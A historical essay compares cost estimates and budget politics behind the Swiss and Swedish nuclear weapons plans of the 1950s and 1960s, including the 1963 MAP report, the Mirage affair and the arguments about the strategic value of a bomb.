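On 4 April 1963, seven weeks before the second referendum on nuclear arms, the General Staff asked Paul Schmid, Walter Winkler and Urs Hochstrasser to find out whether Switzerland could make its own weapons. Hochstrasser was by then the government's delegate for atomic energy. They produced the MAP report, dated 15 November 1963. It was the first Swiss study to treat the bomb as a scientific problem as well as a military one.

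The physicists spread the 720 million francs for uranium weapons over 35 years and the 2,100 million for plutonium weapons over 27. On average, the uranium programme would have cost 21 million francs a year and the plutonium programme 78 million. The plutonium programme would have cost more in total even though it was eight years shorter.

The Swiss study estimated that if Switzerland was in no great hurry, it could probably keep spending below 200 million francs a year while it built the plants, and well below that on average. This ceiling is far too high to be very informative about the uranium programme, because spending 200 million a year would have used up the entire 720 million in less than four years. It fits the plutonium programme better, where spending could have continued at that rate for more than ten years. The study concluded that nuclear weapons were probably within Switzerland's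 means, and added that foreign writers thought so too.

Stussi-Lauterburg dates the same two totals to 28 November 1963 and attributes them to the General Staff's planning office. But Cerutti found both in the MAP report, which the physicists had completed two weeks earlier. The General Staff seems to have adopted the physicists' figures without doing its own calculation, so its estimate does not independently support theirs.

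On 28 November Annasohn, Montmollin's successor, presented the results to three ministers. He told them Switzerland could probably make the weapons and the cost would not be disproportionate, but it certainly did not fit the government's current financial plans. Swiss consumer prices have risen roughly fourfold since then, so the two totals would be about 3 billion and 8 billion francs today.

### How many bombs the money would have bought

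Neither Cerutti nor Stussi-Lauterburg says how many weapons the totals were meant to pay for. The best clue is Annasohn's statement at the same meeting that the General Staff had given the physicists several levels of armament to work with, the lowest being 50 bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tonnes of conventional explosive. The United Nations' *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (1968), a report by experts from twelve countries, puts the Hiroshima bomb at nearly 20 kilotons. Each Swiss bomb would therefore have been at least three times as powerful as that one, and much more powerful than the small battlefield weapons that ministers had described to voters.

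The General Staff had chosen this type because the Mirage, the French fighter that Switzerland had ordered, could carry it. Annasohn said he personally thought 50 bombs were too few, both as an armament and relative to the investment. He added that the size of the force was completely undecided and that the levels had served only as a basis for the physicists' work. On 4 May 1964 the planning office nevertheless listed the same 50 aircraft bombs as its first-level requirement.

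If the MAP totals were for 50 bombs, each bomb would have cost 14 million francs with uranium or 42 million with plutonium, not counting the aircraft. The Mirages were already on order, so the army could have treated them as paid for, but using them to carry bombs would have left fewer fighters for air defence in a war.

Officers also discussed much larger forces. *Swiss planned A-bomb* (Capella, 1995) reports that the chief of staff had recommended more than 500 warheads of up to 100 kilotons by 1963. One option included 30 one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) bombs for retaliation against cities deep in enemy territory. The source is a short newspaper article based on extracts in the Swiss press, and it gets Chaudet's name wrong, so its details need some caution. But a recommendation of that size would fit Annasohn's complaint that 50 bombs were too few.

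The 720 million francs can hardly have been the price of 500 warheads. That would be only 1.4 million each, and five years later the General Staff estimated three to five times as much per warhead for a large arsenal.

### The request for 20 million francs

The physicists recommended three more years of research, which would cost about 20 million francs, already included in their 720 million. Schmid set out the work in an eleven-page paper in March 1964, and on 24 April Annasohn asked Chaudet for the money. He wanted it to look for uranium in Switzerland, make progress on the question of centrifuges, and study weapon technology and ways of testing.

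The list shows how much of the MAP estimate was guesswork. The cost of uranium weapons depends on the price of the uranium and the performance of the enrichment plant, and the General Staff needed three years of research to find out about either. The 20 million would have been less than 3 per cent of the cheaper total, a sensible amount to spend before committing the rest, although it would not have paid for any part of a production plant.

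It is also not known whether the MAP totals included any money for tests. The physicists had pointed out that Sweden had vast empty areas in the north and access to the sea, while Switzerland had no suitable space. In August 1963, while the physicists were working, the Swiss government also decided to join a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. On 8 April 1964 Studer signed a five-page study that proposed exploding devices in caverns, in a region where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres, an area of 13 to 28 square kilometres.

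Secrecy also hindered the request. In May 1964 Annasohn told Chaudet that it went against Schmid's character to lie constantly about the purpose of the research. Schmid wanted to tell the public that the country was studying nuclear weapons but had not decided to acquire them. Annasohn agreed, but nothing came of the idea. By then a large cost overrun on the Mirage had made ministers wary of the army's estimates, and in June the government refused the 20 million and paid for one specialist.

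### Four hundred warheads: the estimate of 1968

In 1968 the General Staff's operations section estimated that a nuclear armament would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year. After fifteen years the army would have 400 warheads for its existing fighters, missile launchers and a guided missile system it had yet to buy. The planners again chose uranium because it was cheaper. If the yearly rate held throughout, the programme would have cost 1,500 to 2,625 million francs, two to nearly four times the uranium estimate of 1963.

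| Estimate | Weapons | Period | Total (million francs) | Average per year (million francs) | Cost per weapon (million francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, uranium | Probably 50 | 35 years | 720 | 21 | 14 |
| 1963, plutonium | Probably 50 | 27 years | 2,100 | 78 | 42 |
| 1968, uranium, low | 400 | 15 years | 1,500 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 1968, uranium, high | 400 | 15 years | 2,625 | 175 | 6.6 |

The larger arsenal accounts for most of the increase. The army now wanted eight times as many warheads in less than half the time, so it would have needed a much bigger enrichment plant and had to pay for it sooner. Swiss prices had also risen by about a fifth since 1963. The 1968 figure may include some items that the MAP report left out, such as part of the missile system, but Stussi-Lauterburg's short account does not make this clear.

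The estimated cost per weapon had fallen. At the 1963 cost per weapon, 400 weapons would have cost 5,760 million francs. Some saving is reasonable, because a programme pays for research, weapon design and testing only once. Magnusson's figures for Sweden show the same effect on a smaller scale. But a saving of more than half, and perhaps nearly three quarters, is a lot to expect from a plant that nobody in Switzerland had designed in detail.

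The Swiss estimate looks even more doubtful beside the Swedish ones. In 1965 Sweden's planners expected to pay the equivalent of about 1,650 million francs for a hundred weapons with their carriers. In 1968 the Swiss planners hoped to get 400 warheads for between slightly less than that and 60 per cent more. The cost of carriers explains some of the difference, and the choice of uranium may explain more. Either way, the Swiss were counting on a technology that the Swedes had left out of their calculations.

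### Why uranium looked cheaper in Switzerland

In 1955 Magnusson had found that plutonium would be cheaper than uranium for a Swedish bomb, but eight years later the Swiss physicists found that it would cost almost three times as much. At Magnusson's costs for three weapons a year, adjusted for inflation and converted into Swiss francs, a plutonium programme would have cost about 1,000 million francs and enrichment by gas diffusion about 2,300 million. These totals assume that a plant took five years to build and then ran until the end of the period in the MAP report. Compared with them, the Swiss estimate was about twice as high for plutonium and less than a third as high for uranium. Both differences are large, though the comparison is rough because the two countries may have had different numbers of weapons in mind.

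The uranium price was probably low because of the centrifuge. Magnusson had priced gas diffusion, whose pumps use a lot of electricity, and had expected it to cost twice as much to run as the plutonium route. A centrifuge needs a small fraction of the power. It also suits a small country because engineers can start with a few machines and add more later.

Stussi-Lauterburg and Cerutti do not say directly which method the MAP physicists assumed. But the 1964 request was for centrifuge research, as was part of the work that the government approved in January 1966. If the physicists had assumed gas diffusion, it would be hard to explain their low figure or why the General Staff then wanted to study a different machine.

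In 1963 no Western country enriched uranium with centrifuges on an industrial scale. The Swiss were comparing a plutonium process that several countries had built and paid for with an enrichment process that existed mainly in laboratories, so their estimate for enrichment may have been more optimistic.

Estimates of plutonium's cost had meanwhile risen, as the Swedish figures for a separation plant and a weapons reactor show. The Swiss physicists worked eight years after Magnusson and could draw on what others had learned in between. Sweden's later planners also knew about these increases, but they seem to have priced only plutonium from 1957 onwards, so they never repeated the comparison that had favoured it.

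Sweden also had more reason to stay with plutonium, because its planners hoped for years that civilian power stations would bear part of the cost. Switzerland had a heavy-water research reactor, Diorit, at Würenlingen, and industry was building an experimental power station at Lucens in the canton of Vaud. A weapons programme could have learned from both, but neither gave the army a ready source of plutonium on the scale of Marviken. A Swiss estimate that had to include the full cost of a new reactor and a reprocessing plant would naturally be high.

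Uranium supply mattered less to the choice, because both routes needed more than Switzerland had. Switzerland had asked China for uranium in 1947 and South Africa later. In 1954 Belgium sold it ten tonnes from the Congo, with British and American consent. About half went to the army, which kept it at the Wimmis powder factory. The stock was officially secret, although a member of parliament described it in an illustrated magazine in 1958.

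By FOA's 1954 figures, a plutonium programme needed at least 100 tonnes of uranium to fill the reactors at the start, then roughly ten tonnes for every weapon. The Swiss army's share would not have been enough for one bomb. Enrichment would have used the uranium somewhat more efficiently, but ten tonnes contain only about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, and a plant cannot recover all of it. To build fifty bombs, Switzerland would have needed a domestic mine or a foreign supplier willing to sell without conditions, whereas Sweden could if necessary extract uranium from its own shale.

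### How firm the figures were

Swiss officials could not check their estimates against a programme of their own, so the best test of them is what other countries had already spent. The United Nations report covers the economic burden of nuclear weapons and has an annex on the basic costs of warheads, but it is a weaker test because it provides another estimate. Its twelve experts reached unanimous conclusions in October 1967. One of them was Martin Fehrm, the head of FOA, so the report was not wholly independent of the Swedish work.

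In *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a secret CIA study from about 1965, Smith used French budgets, press reports and parliamentary papers to work out what France had spent. The French government put the cost of its gas diffusion plant at Pierrelatte at just over 1,000 million dollars, and unofficial estimates reached 1,200 million. The entire Swiss uranium programme would have cost about 165 million dollars, less than a sixth of the cost of this one plant.

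If centrifuges had failed and Switzerland had fallen back on diffusion, it could not have kept to 720 million francs. A Swiss plant for 50 bombs would have been much smaller than Pierrelatte, which France built to supply a strategic force, but small plants are expensive for what they produce. The United States had paid 2,300 million dollars for three diffusion plants, each much larger than Pierrelatte. After allowing for economies of scale, Smith calculated that the French were paying 25 to 50 per cent more than the Americans had paid for comparable early facilities.

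French spending also gives a rough check on the plutonium figure, since France's first bombs used plutonium. Smith attributed about 12.5 billion francs of French nuclear spending through 1964 to military purposes, at least 9.8 billion of it from 1960 onward. That leaves at most 2.7 billion francs, or about 550 million dollars at Smith's exchange rate, for the years before France's first test in February 1960. The Swiss plutonium programme would have cost 480 million dollars.

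The two sums are close, but they cover different things. France's spending went towards a first explosion, while the Swiss physicists' estimate covered a finished arsenal and many years of running the plants. France had also paid for factories that could support a much larger force. The comparison also depends on how Smith divided the cost of shared research centres, mines and reactors between military and civilian uses. Smith charged 6 billion of the 10 billion francs to the military side and admitted that the result depended heavily on assumptions. FOA and AB Atomenergi had argued over the same difficulty in Sweden.

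Sweden's estimates are not much more plausible by this measure. The 1,950 million kronor of 1965 were worth about 377 million dollars, roughly two thirds of what France had spent before its first test, by Smith's figures, and were supposed to cover a hundred weapons and their carriers. FOA could at least correct its mistakes from one study to the next, whereas the Swiss had one study by three part-time authors and no earlier estimate to compare it with.

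Smith also explains why a country with no plants of its own should be wary of foreign prices. American costs depend on American experience and the suppliers around American plants. An estimate for Pierrelatte based on what the United States would have paid at the time would have been "so low as to be very misleading". The Swiss physicists had no domestic plants to measure, so they must have relied heavily on foreign information of this kind.

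Switzerland's studies warned of a shortage of specialists as well as the expense. By 1967 the planning office wanted a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members over five years. The group was meant only for preparatory work, whereas Sweden's FOA had expected in 1957 to need up to 387 people for its weapons work. Nello Celio, Chaudet's successor, still found the Swiss proposal too large and allowed only two or three people to work on the subject full time.

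The plutonium estimate was probably sounder, because it priced equipment that other countries had operated. The uranium estimate is better read as the price of a Swiss bomb if centrifuges worked and someone supplied the uranium. The army's first figure for the Mirage had to be raised by about two thirds, even though the aircraft already existed. The same increase would have brought the uranium estimate to about 1,200 million francs, and the overrun could easily have been larger because the programme relied on unproven centrifuges.

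Switzerland's experience with its own reactor gave little reason for confidence. In 1962 Streuli, by then out of government, thought a serious accident at Lucens was impossible. On 21 January 1969 a fuel element exploded as operators brought the reactor into service, and the underground cavern was so contaminated that cleaning it took years, according to the publisher Chronos Verlag. Later that year, six years after the MAP report, the finance administration refused to put 1.5 million francs into the 1970 budget to develop centrifuges, which a cheap Swiss bomb probably depended on.

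## What the money and the scientists would have been taken from

None of the planners who priced the bomb in Sweden or Switzerland concluded that the country could not afford it. Sweden's Nuclear Device Group expected a hundred weapons to take between 2.7 and 5 per cent of the defence budget, and the Swiss physicists of 1963 thought nuclear weapons were probably within their country's means. Yet people often explain both renunciations by saying that the bomb was simply too expensive. Since the money existed, the claim has to mean something like this:

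1. A nuclear programme had a price.
2. The defence budget would not grow to cover it.
3. The armed forces would therefore have had to give up something else.
4. What they gave up would have been worth more than the bomb.

The programme certainly had a price, even if the estimates of it were shaky. The rest of the argument is less secure.

### The Swedish defence budget

From 1958, Sweden's four non-communist parties agreed on defence spending for three or four years at a time, according to the US State Department intelligence memo *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney, 1967). Their 1963 agreement let the budget grow by 2.5 per cent a year above inflation to pay for modern equipment.

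That growth could have paid for a nuclear weapons programme. The defence budget for 1966/67 was 4,800 million kronor, so a 2.5 per cent increase was worth 120 million. The 1965 estimate for a hundred weapons was 1,950 million, or 195 million a year over ten years. If the agreed increases had continued, a little more than a year and a half of growth would have covered the programme's annual cost, leaving the later increases for other things.

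In January 1967 the government proposed to end real increases in the defence budget, letting it rise only with prices, and to hold spending at that level for the next four years. Inflation was high, and the Social Democrats had just lost heavily in local elections. The proposal was 545 million kronor below what the Supreme Commander, Torsten Rapp, had requested. By Denney's figures, the shortfall would reach 6,640 million over seven years, more than three times the estimated price of the bomb. From then on, the money for a nuclear programme would have had to come from other weapons.

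But by then the government had already refused to pay for preparations. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor in the 1966 budget for research that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, granted 3 million and assigned it to other work, such as long-term defence planning. Jonter regards this as the practical end of the Swedish plans. The government was already looking for savings that year, but 3 million kronor was less than a thousandth of the defence budget. Andersson said he objected to the direction of the research. In 1960 he had turned down a request for 5.6 million on similar grounds, because parliament had allowed only research into protection.

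These refusals show that the government could stop the programme without ever comparing its full cost with anything else. They do not prove that it would have accepted that cost, because it may have refused after already deciding that the programme was too expensive.

### Why the services did not want to pay

The Nuclear Device Group compared the bomb's cost with the whole defence budget, but a service chief would have compared it with the much smaller sum not yet committed. Suppose a country spends 100 million kronor a year on defence, and 60 million of it goes on pay, training and upkeep. Aircraft and ships already on order take 32 of the remaining 40 million. A nuclear programme costing 5 million would take 5 per cent of the budget, but more than 60 per cent of the 8 million that planners can still allocate. Anyone with another new project then has to compete for the last 3 million, and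 may well oppose the bomb even while agreeing that the country can afford it.

Jonter reports that Sweden's army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear money and feared for their own share of future budgets. The air force worried that the government might reduce or cancel its new fighter to pay for the weapons. Both fears could have come true at once, because if the government had counted the warheads as air force spending, the air force would have had a larger budget but fewer aircraft.

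The fighter was presumably the Viggen, which was due to enter production at the end of the 1960s. The Nuclear Device Group's shorter programme ran from 1965 to 1975, so spending on the aircraft and the bomb would probably have peaked at about the same time. The group also listed the Viggen as a possible carrier. Funding the warheads therefore risked leaving the air force with fewer of the aircraft that would have carried them.

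In the spring of 1961, the air force's representative told the group drafting the Supreme Commander's 1962 defence plan that it needed to make clear which conventional arms the nuclear money could buy. The representative also said that the head of the air force, Rapp, shared the representative's doubts. Rapp replaced the pro-nuclear Swedlund as Supreme Commander that October. The historian Wilhelm Agrell found these remarks in the secret papers behind the plan, and Gerner reports them in *The Swedish Defense Doctrine in the Postwar Era*.

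The Defence Staff decided to concentrate on proposals that all the services could support and that stayed within reasonable economic limits. Agrell found that these limits left no room for nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Device Group's finding, for the same plan, that the budget had room for a hundred weapons. The most likely explanation is that the group had to show that the cost would fit the budget, while the Defence Staff needed a plan that the army, navy and air force would all support.

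Agrell thinks the air force turned against the bomb to protect itself as an organisation. Costs were rising, it had no suitable aircraft for the weapons, and above all it wanted to keep the squadrons it had. SAAB had been designing a bomber, the A 36, that could have carried heavy nuclear bombs to Soviet territory, but the project ended in 1957. The Nuclear Device Group thought the existing Lansen would do instead. This probably made the bomb less attractive to the air force, since it would have gained a new task without a new aircraft.

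Gerner gives more weight to politics. In his view, the officers must have realised by the late 1950s that they could no longer count on getting a bomb, and the nuclear passages in the 1962 plan were only an orderly retreat. The dates are consistent with this. In December 1959, more than a year before the air force raised its question, a Social Democratic committee had rejected research aimed directly at making weapons. If the bomb already looked unlikely, the air force gave up very little by preferring fighters. The rivalry made the bomb easier to abandon, but it might have mattered much less under a government that wanted one.

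Rapp's later conduct also complicates Agrell's account. In May 1966, as Supreme Commander, he asked for money to cut the time needed to make a weapon from about seven years to four. Denney says Rapp had consistently held that Sweden could not defend itself effectively in the 1970s without nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Question Continues to Plague Swedish Government* (Hughes 1966), another State Department memo, treated his reported request for funds as part of a pro-nuclear "propaganda campaign". Rapp may have changed his mind, or he may have been willing to support a bomb once the air force was no longer his only responsibility.

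The Viggen strained the air force's budget even without a nuclear weapons programme. In 1967 Rapp warned that under the government's budget the number of squadrons might have to fall by half, because the new aircraft took so much of the money. The Social Democrats wanted to know whether anti-aircraft missiles could replace the interceptor version. Military chiefs often make dire predictions about cuts, and Gerner mentions a half-serious "Wiberg's law", under which a defence force can do wonders with three per cent more money and nothing at all with one per cent less. But even if Rapp exaggerated a good deal, there was little money to spare for a nuclear programme in the late 1960s.

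It is much harder to show that the aircraft were worth more than the bomb. Gerner reports no answer to the air force's question of 1961. The Nuclear Device Group concluded that the benefits of the weapons outweighed the risks, but as Jonter describes its report, it compared having them with not having them and did not work out what 1,115 or 1,988 million kronor would have bought in fighters, tanks or ships. The services preferred conventional arms, but their preference doesn't establish that those arms would have defended Sweden best.

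Lars Wallin, a researcher at FOA, wrote in 1979 that Swedes had become convinced that a defence designed for nuclear war "could not be achieved at reasonable costs". An army that plans to fight with nuclear weapons must also protect and disperse its troops, aircraft and supplies so that they can survive a nuclear attack. None of the totals from the 1950s and 1960s seems to have included this. If Wallin is right, the full cost would have been well above 1,950 million kronor, and the bomb might have increased the need for other military spending while also competing with it for money.

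### The shortage of researchers

The experts who reviewed Eklund's 1953 study were worried about staffing as well as money. The programme needed at least a hundred graduates, and the reviewers wanted someone to consider how losing so many qualified researchers would affect other parts of society. They concluded that the military programme should wait a few years while work on nuclear energy continued as before.

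The reviewers had interests of their own, since Jonter notes that AB Atomenergi and the Atomic Committee also had to consider the needs of universities and industry. But they knew better than most how few specialists there were. Three of them were leading professors, Hannes Alfvén, The Svedberg and Torsten Gustafson. Gustafson was an old college friend of Prime Minister Erlander and his personal adviser on nuclear matters, so Erlander probably heard about the shortage directly.

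FOA had already experienced the shortage. In 1950/51 the government refused it new posts. For 1952/53 FOA asked for 2.4 million kronor more for certain research and got 500,000, again with no new posts. The government blamed the state of the nation's finances. FOA's physics department therefore planned to do very little basic research on bomb design, because it needed its few people to develop instruments for measuring radioactivity. The records rarely show so directly what nuclear weapons research was competing with.

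Later figures suggest that research on a bomb would not have needed many more people than research on protection alone. In 1958 FOA prepared two programmes for parliament to choose between. The one leading to a bomb needed 395 staff and 120 million kronor, and the one limited to protection needed 283 staff and 100 million. Sweden wanted to understand nuclear weapons in any case, if only to defend itself against them, so the decision to avoid bomb design saved only 112 people and 20 million kronor. Production would have needed far more staff, and Magnusson had expected it to take 800 to 900 people to make five weapons a year.

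Some of those people would still have contributed to civilian work. In 1949 FOA had listed training nuclear researchers among its tasks, and it shared its results with AB Atomenergi. Magnusson counted efficient use of scarce staff among the advantages of a joint plutonium programme. This was a reasonable hope in 1955, when the same engineers could work on heavy-water reactors for both electricity and bombs. It became much less reasonable once the power industry turned to American enriched uranium, because a weapons programme would then have needed engineers for a type of reactor that nobody else wanted.

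The researchers' later work gives some idea of their value elsewhere. Nuclear weapons research, including work on protection, made up 26.5 per cent of FOA's research in 1965/66 and 20 per cent two years later. From 1968 FOA deliberately moved people and equipment into materials research, and in 1970 it turned its nuclear chemistry department into a materials department. Many other researchers went to work on disarmament, and Sweden used their knowledge in international negotiations. Nobody seems to have estimated what this was worth, though for a small country it may have been a larger gain than the money saved.

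### Welfare, conventional forces and a bomb

Cole argues that because the Social Democrats were committed to the welfare state, Sweden in the end had to choose between strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons.

The sums do not support this. Denney's figures imply that Sweden's gross national product (GNP), the country's total yearly income, was about 139,000 million kronor in 1967. A programme costing 195 million a year would have taken 0.14 per cent of it. Planners usually underestimate the cost of such programmes, but even at three times the price, the bomb would have taken less than half a per cent. Since 1958, Sweden had spent about 4.5 per cent of GNP on defence while maintaining a welfare state. The 1967 budget reduced that share to 3.7 per cent. Keeping to the old share would have provided about 1,100 million kronor more a year, over five times the yearly cost of the bomb.

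Cole's argument works better as an account of how politicians behaved. Taxes were already high, and no party wanted to raise them much. The party leaders agreed on a total for defence and left the services to divide it up, so the services had to choose between nuclear and conventional weapons even though the country could have paid for both. But the parties could have raised the total for a weapon they thought essential. The limit is therefore better evidence of how much they wanted a bomb than of what Sweden could afford.

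Other parts of the record support this. Cole concludes that politics, not a lack of technology, ended the programme. Jonter names public opposition, the conflict with civilian nuclear power, American pressure and growing international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons as reasons. He does not present the list as complete, but price is not on it.

### The Mirage affair

Swiss defence spending had critics too. In December 1954 Samuel Chevalier launched a popular initiative to halve military spending and use the money for other projects. Parliament declared it void. He submitted two more in October 1956, but Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising within weeks, and halving the army's budget no longer looked realistic.

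On 25 April 1961 the Swiss government asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage III S fighters from France, and parliament approved. A nuclear role for the aircraft had been discussed from the beginning. Etienne Primault, the commander of the air force, had said in 1957 that with an aircraft like the Mirage, which could carry atom bombs as far as Moscow, one could well imagine using the bombs on enemy territory.

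Three years later, on 24 April 1964, the government asked for another 576 million francs, according to Stussi-Lauterburg. The price of each aircraft had risen from 8.7 to about 14.5 million francs. Parliament responded with the modern Swiss state's first parliamentary inquiry. The investigating committees, led by Kurt Furgler and Gion Darms, published their report on 1 September. They found that parliament "was indeed misled" and demanded that the government ensure parliament could believe such requests in future.

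Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft. At the new price, the original 871 million francs would have paid for about 60. Parliament also called for a chief of armament, a panel of defence experts and much tighter control of costs and delivery dates, and it wanted the army to separate the development of new equipment from its purchase. Chief of the General Staff Annasohn and Primault both lost their posts.

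Annasohn asked Chaudet for the 20 million francs for nuclear preparations on 24 April 1964, the same day that the government asked for the extra Mirage money. The sum was only about 3.5 per cent of the Mirage overrun, but the timing was very bad. Any nuclear money had to appear separately in the budget, so parliament would have had to vote openly on preparations for a bomb while it was investigating the department that wanted them.

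The Federal Council dealt with the request on 5 June, almost three months before the inquiry reported. It took note of the MAP report and instructed the military department and the department for transport and energy to prepare the material for a decision over about three years, the period Annasohn had asked for. Instead of 20 million francs, it agreed to pay for one specialist on the General Staff. It also repeated that nobody was to approach a foreign government without its permission.

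The affair also made the bomb less attractive, because each Mirage assigned to a nuclear mission became harder to spare. The planning office set its first requirement, 50 bombs for the Mirage, when Switzerland still expected to have 100 of them. With 57, an attack using all 50 bombs, one per aircraft, would have left seven Mirages for everything else, even if every one was fit to fly. Aircraft could have flown more than once, but the same force also had to defend Swiss airspace.

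### Cost or trust in the estimates

Uranium weapons were estimated to cost 720 million francs over 35 years, less than the price parliament had originally accepted for the Mirages. With the supplement, the 100 aircraft would have cost about 1,450 million, twice the estimate for the weapons. If ministers had believed that estimate, cost alone would be a poor explanation for their decision.

Ministers had good reason not to believe the estimate. The Military Department had been wrong by two thirds about the cost of an aircraft, and its price for a bomb depended on unproven centrifuges. Ministers could not tell whether the programme would cost 720 million francs or several times that. The 20 million francs would have bought better information, the usual remedy, but that information would have come from the same department.

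Stussi-Lauterburg calls the affair the decisive turning point and writes that it broke parliament's trust in the government and the government's trust in the Military Department. Later events support him. In December 1964 a member of parliament, Helmut Hubacher, asked whether the department had a body working on nuclear weapons and who belonged to it. In October 1965 ministers agreed that civilian nuclear questions had clear priority. When they approved further nuclear studies in January 1966, they put the transport and energy department in charge. That fits a government that still wanted answers but no longer wanted them from the army, although it also suited ministers who cared more about power stations.

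Distrust was only part of the reason for the refusal. The Federal Council had restrained the officers in 1960, long before the overrun, and in November 1963 Annasohn had admitted that a bomb did not fit the government's financial plan. Cost also mattered more than a comparison with 720 million francs suggests, because Switzerland might have had to turn to plutonium, at 2,100 million, if centrifuges had failed. The Mirage affair explains why the refusal came in June 1964 and why it was so complete, but the ministers might still have decided against a bomb without it.

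In 1969 the finance administration refused to put 1.5 million francs into the 1970 budget for developing centrifuges. The sum was too small for cost to be a plausible reason, at about a hundredth of what the General Staff expected a nuclear force to cost each year. Nello Celio, the finance minister, knew the General Staff's nuclear plans well and had never thought much of them. As head of the Military Department until 1 July 1968, he had kept the nuclear staff very small, and in May 1968 he had rejected a secret committee to coordinate the work.

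## What a bomb would have added to Western protection

Ministers in Sweden and Switzerland turned down requests for nuclear funding so small that cost can hardly have been the main reason. They may have doubted that a bomb would do much for their countries. Its value depended on how well the country could defend itself without one, which depended partly on outside protection, the expectation that another power would defend the country, with or without a treaty.

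The value of a bomb to Sweden depended on how likely Western help was, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose Sweden would survive a Soviet attack 60 per cent of the time with Western help and 20 per cent of the time without it, and that a bomb would raise those figures to 65 and 40 per cent. The bomb would then add 5 percentage points if help was certain and 20 if nobody was going to help. If help was as likely as not, the bomb would add 12.5 points, raising Sweden's overall chance of survival from 40 to 52.5 per cent.

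A bomb might also change the odds of getting help. If it annoyed the United States so much that the chance of help fell from 50 to 30 per cent, the gain would shrink to 7.5 points. If it ended all hope of help, Sweden would be back at 40 per cent and would have gained nothing from the bomb. No Swedish or Swiss planner seems to have made such a calculation, but most of the arguments officials made were about one of these numbers.

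### What Swedish officers wanted the bomb for

When Nils Swedlund, the Supreme Commander, called for nuclear weapons in 1954, he was thinking mainly of an invasion. An army coming by sea has to gather its ships in port, cross the Baltic together and land in a few places. A single tactical weapon could destroy a force concentrated like that. The enemy would therefore have to spread out its forces, and Swedish troops could then fight one group at a time. Swedlund treated deterrence as a further benefit.

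Swedlund wrote in 1954 that Sweden could not resist a great power for long without outside support, so it had to hold out until states with an interest in helping could do so. In the classified version he added that direct help would come only long after the war began. Western strategic bombing might help sooner, but the Western powers would choose the targets to suit themselves. The fullest account of his assumptions is the Commission on Neutrality Policy's *Had there been a war* (1994), the report of a government inquiry into Sweden's secret preparations for Western help.

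In 1956 officials at the Ministry of Defence distinguished direct Western help, such as supplies or air strikes on an invasion force, from the indirect help Sweden would get when Western attacks elsewhere tied down Soviet forces. Their first example of direct help was an atomic strike on an invasion fleet while it was gathering, which is exactly what Swedish officers wanted their own bombs for. A Swedish bomb would therefore have duplicated something the West might do anyway, but Sweden could count on having it in time. This advantage mattered because the officials thought direct help unlikely in the opening phase of a major war.

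In the early 1950s an American officer told Swedish colleagues that Sweden need not buy heavy bombers, because the American and British air forces could fly those missions with atomic bombs. Later in the decade a few senior American officers suggested that the United States might supply Sweden with nuclear weapons in an emergency. The State Department took almost the opposite view, and Sweden would have been unwise to plan on such an offer.

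Swedlund revised his assessment in 1957. He now thought a major war would probably begin with a short nuclear exchange between the great powers, in which Western attacks on Soviet bases and ports would also help Sweden. He was more worried about a war in which neither side used nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union could then spare larger forces to attack Sweden. He also argued that a stronger defence made Western help more likely to arrive in time. On that view, a bomb would have given that help more time to arrive, but Sweden would still have needed it.

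### Bindschedler's condition

Swiss officers argued for the bomb as a means of dissuasion, to convince any attacker that the losses from taking Switzerland would outweigh the gains. In the spring of 1957, the Swiss Officers Association endorsed nuclear arms as an important reinforcement of national defence. That same year, the secret commission warned of a "military vacuum" that would tempt the Soviet Union. According to Stussi-Lauterburg, the officers who advised the military minister mostly thought of a Swiss bomb as a battlefield weapon. The air force commander's idea of bombing enemy territory was politically unacceptable.

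On 7 October 1958 Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador in a written note that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. Until then, he wrote, the problem did not arise. Three months earlier the government had publicly declared that the army needed nuclear weapons. Bindschedler had argued that a neutral state had a duty to acquire them if nothing else could defend its territory, so he presumably thought other means could still defend Switzerland.

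His condition makes sense if a bomb is worth more when neighbours have one. West Germany was the neighbour that worried the Swiss. Stussi-Lauterburg writes that uncertainty over a "feared" German bomb slowed the Swiss effort, and that most of the country's leaders had been shaped by holding out against Hitler. Stussi-Lauterburg also gives a German bomb, combined with the collapse of the NPT, as an example of what could have reopened the question after Switzerland signed the treaty.

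Western protection would have been least useful against a nuclear-armed West Germany, which was itself a member of NATO. NATO had good reasons of its own to oppose a Soviet advance through Switzerland, so a Swiss bomb would have added more to the country's security against West Germany than against the Soviet Union. That danger was remote, though, since West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

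France ended the three-power monopoly by testing a bomb in February 1960, but the Swiss government still refused to let the General Staff approach suppliers. That June, ministers told parliament that Switzerland currently had no way to buy or make nuclear arms but should not abandon the idea. China tested a bomb in 1964, yet in its June 1966 defence concept the government still held that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. Bindschedler's condition was therefore never a commitment to build a bomb, since the government had not acted after two more states acquired one. The condition also suited ministers who preferred to wait.

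### The case against

Opponents argued that having a bomb would make a country more likely to be attacked. Friedrich Wahlen had made this point about Switzerland in 1946, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander came to a similar view about Sweden. Swedlund's 1954 report supports a counterargument, because it explains why Sweden was already a likely target. The country lay under the bomber routes between the two blocs, and a large invasion of Norway from the east would need Swedish roads and railways.

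This reply works well for the risk of war but less well for the risk of nuclear attack. An enemy has less reason to use nuclear weapons early against a country that has none to destroy. In the invented example, suppose Sweden had a 50 per cent chance of being attacked in a major war. If the bomb raised that chance above about 63 per cent, Sweden would be worse off, despite the better odds of surviving each attack.

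Russia still makes the argument. In August 2026 its ambassador in Stockholm, Sergey Belyaev, said Moscow would take into account the possibility of nuclear weapons in Sweden, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Factor Possible Nuclear Weapons on Swedish Soil* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Moscow has an interest in discouraging such a deployment, so the warning is weak evidence of what Russia would do.

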